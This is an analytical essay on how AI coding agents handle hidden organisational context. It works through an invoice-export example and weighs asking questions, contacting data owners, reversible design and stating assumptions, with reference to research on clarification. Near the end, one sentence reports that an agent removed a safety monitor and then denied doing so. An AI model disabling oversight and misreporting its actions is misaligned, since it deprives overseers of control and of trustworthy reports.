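The calculation assumes that the agent has identified the question. An agent that never considers foreign currencies won't ask about them and will leave them out. If the true chance that they will be needed is 30%, leaving them out adds 6 days of work on average. A perfect answer would save this agent 4.5 days on average, one day more than it would save an agent that used the correct odds.

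A company can get around this by requiring the agent to ask a question after certain kinds of change, whatever the agent believes. These might include sending customers' data out of a system, deleting records and creating a dependency on another team's database. The invoice export would fall under the first, and a direct read under the third. PRAXIS delivers its lessons automatically for the same reason.

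Fixed rules also produce unnecessary questions. If one question in five reveals a problem and each takes half an hour to answer, the company spends two and a half hours on each problem it finds. Asking saves time only if the problem would otherwise have taken longer than that to fix.

The questions should be open enough to reveal something the agent hasn't thought of. Asking "Does any rule outside this repository apply to exporting invoices?" might uncover the auditors' rule, while asking whether the file should list the newest invoices first won't.

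### Experiments on noticing and asking

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tests how agents handle missing information in programming tasks. It uses an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks that people have checked, and evaluates three steps separately: noticing that the instructions are incomplete, asking useful questions, and using the answers to do the task better.

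The models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. This makes it hard to set a sensible rule for when an agent should ask for clarification, because an agent that asks more often will also interrupt people whose instructions were already complete. The tests used older models than companies use now, so the failure may have become less common.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which questions help most with software tasks. It limited the agent to one round of clarification, measured how different types of information affected success, and used the results to design a method for training models to ask better questions. It also considered which questions people can answer.

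The agent should ask questions that matter to the design and that the person it asks can answer. For the invoice export, "Will the company sell Billing?" is important, but Reporting's manager probably can't answer it. She can easily say which date format she prefers, but that hardly affects the design. "Who in Billing approves new uses of invoice data?" is more useful because she can probably find out, and the approver may know things she doesn't.

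Neither study tests the organisational problem directly. Removing details from a bug report leaves a gap in the task, whereas the request for an invoice export looks complete. A closer test would tell one simulated employee the auditors' rule and another the history of the quarrel, then give the agent an ordinary request from a third person. Researchers could measure whether the agent asked questions, whom it asked, and what it did when the answers conflicted. They should also include tasks with no hidden context, so that they can count unnecessary questions.

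### Options for the invoice export

The simplest option is to ask the manager who made the request. She can say what the export is for and whether it is urgent, and she may remember the auditors once the agent asks about outside rules. But because she wants the button, she may be too optimistic about Billing's reaction, so her assurance that Billing won't mind is weaker evidence than Billing's own answer.

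The agent could instead send each question to the owner of the matter, asking Billing about its data and the finance department about the log. These people are more likely to know the answer and have the authority to give it. Most practitioners surveyed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* rated it effective to pause until a developer found the missing knowledge. But owners can be slow to reply, and after the outage Billing might use the question to block the project. Ownership records may also be out of date.

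The agent may not be free to contact the owner itself. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI allowed a model to advise a user about a difficult colleague but forbade it to message the colleague on its own initiative. An agent following that rule would draft a note to Billing and let the manager send it, unless the company had already authorised the agent to contact other teams. The manager might also know that Billing would respond better to a phone call.

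A reversible design reduces the work needed to correct a wrong guess. The agent could put all the code that fetches invoices in one module, so that a later switch between the interface and another source affects only that module. In the voucher example, suppose one day of preparation would cut the later work from 20 days to eight. The average work would be 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 days, less than building everything now or leaving it out without preparation. A perfect answer would then save only 1.9 days on average, because a wrong guess would take less work to correct.

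OpenAI's 2025 Spec also favoured reversible actions, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. However, code can be easy to change even when its effects are permanent. If the export runs for three months without a log, the agent can add one in minutes, but it may be unable to find out who downloaded which invoices during those months. Preparing for changes that never come also wastes work.

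Stating the assumption takes very little effort. The agent could write in its proposal: "This export uses Billing's interface and logs every download. I found no written policy on exports, so finance should confirm that the log is sufficient." Anyone who knows the assumption is wrong can then object. But the people who read the proposal may know no more than the agent, and busy reviewers may skip the note. The agent also can't state an assumption it doesn't know it is making.

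An agent's account of its own work may also be false. Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Even a truthful explanation can cause harm if it reveals a secret. KIberblick describes a rule in the new Spec that information suitable for a private answer may not belong in a message to others. An agent that learned of the sale from a confidential document shouldn't give the sale as its reason for choosing the interface.

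An agent can reasonably proceed without comment when a choice is easy to change and affects nobody else, such as where the button goes on the dashboard. This saves everyone time, and a human developer would do the same. But an agent that knows little about the company may wrongly treat other choices, such as the direct read, as equally harmless.

The agent can combine these options. For the invoice export, it could use Billing's interface through a separate module, write a log, and test the button with invented invoices while the manager checks with Billing and finance. If Billing took a week to reply, the agent would still have finished most of the work. But the button should stay off for real customers until finance has approved the log, because nobody may be able to reconstruct missing records afterwards.
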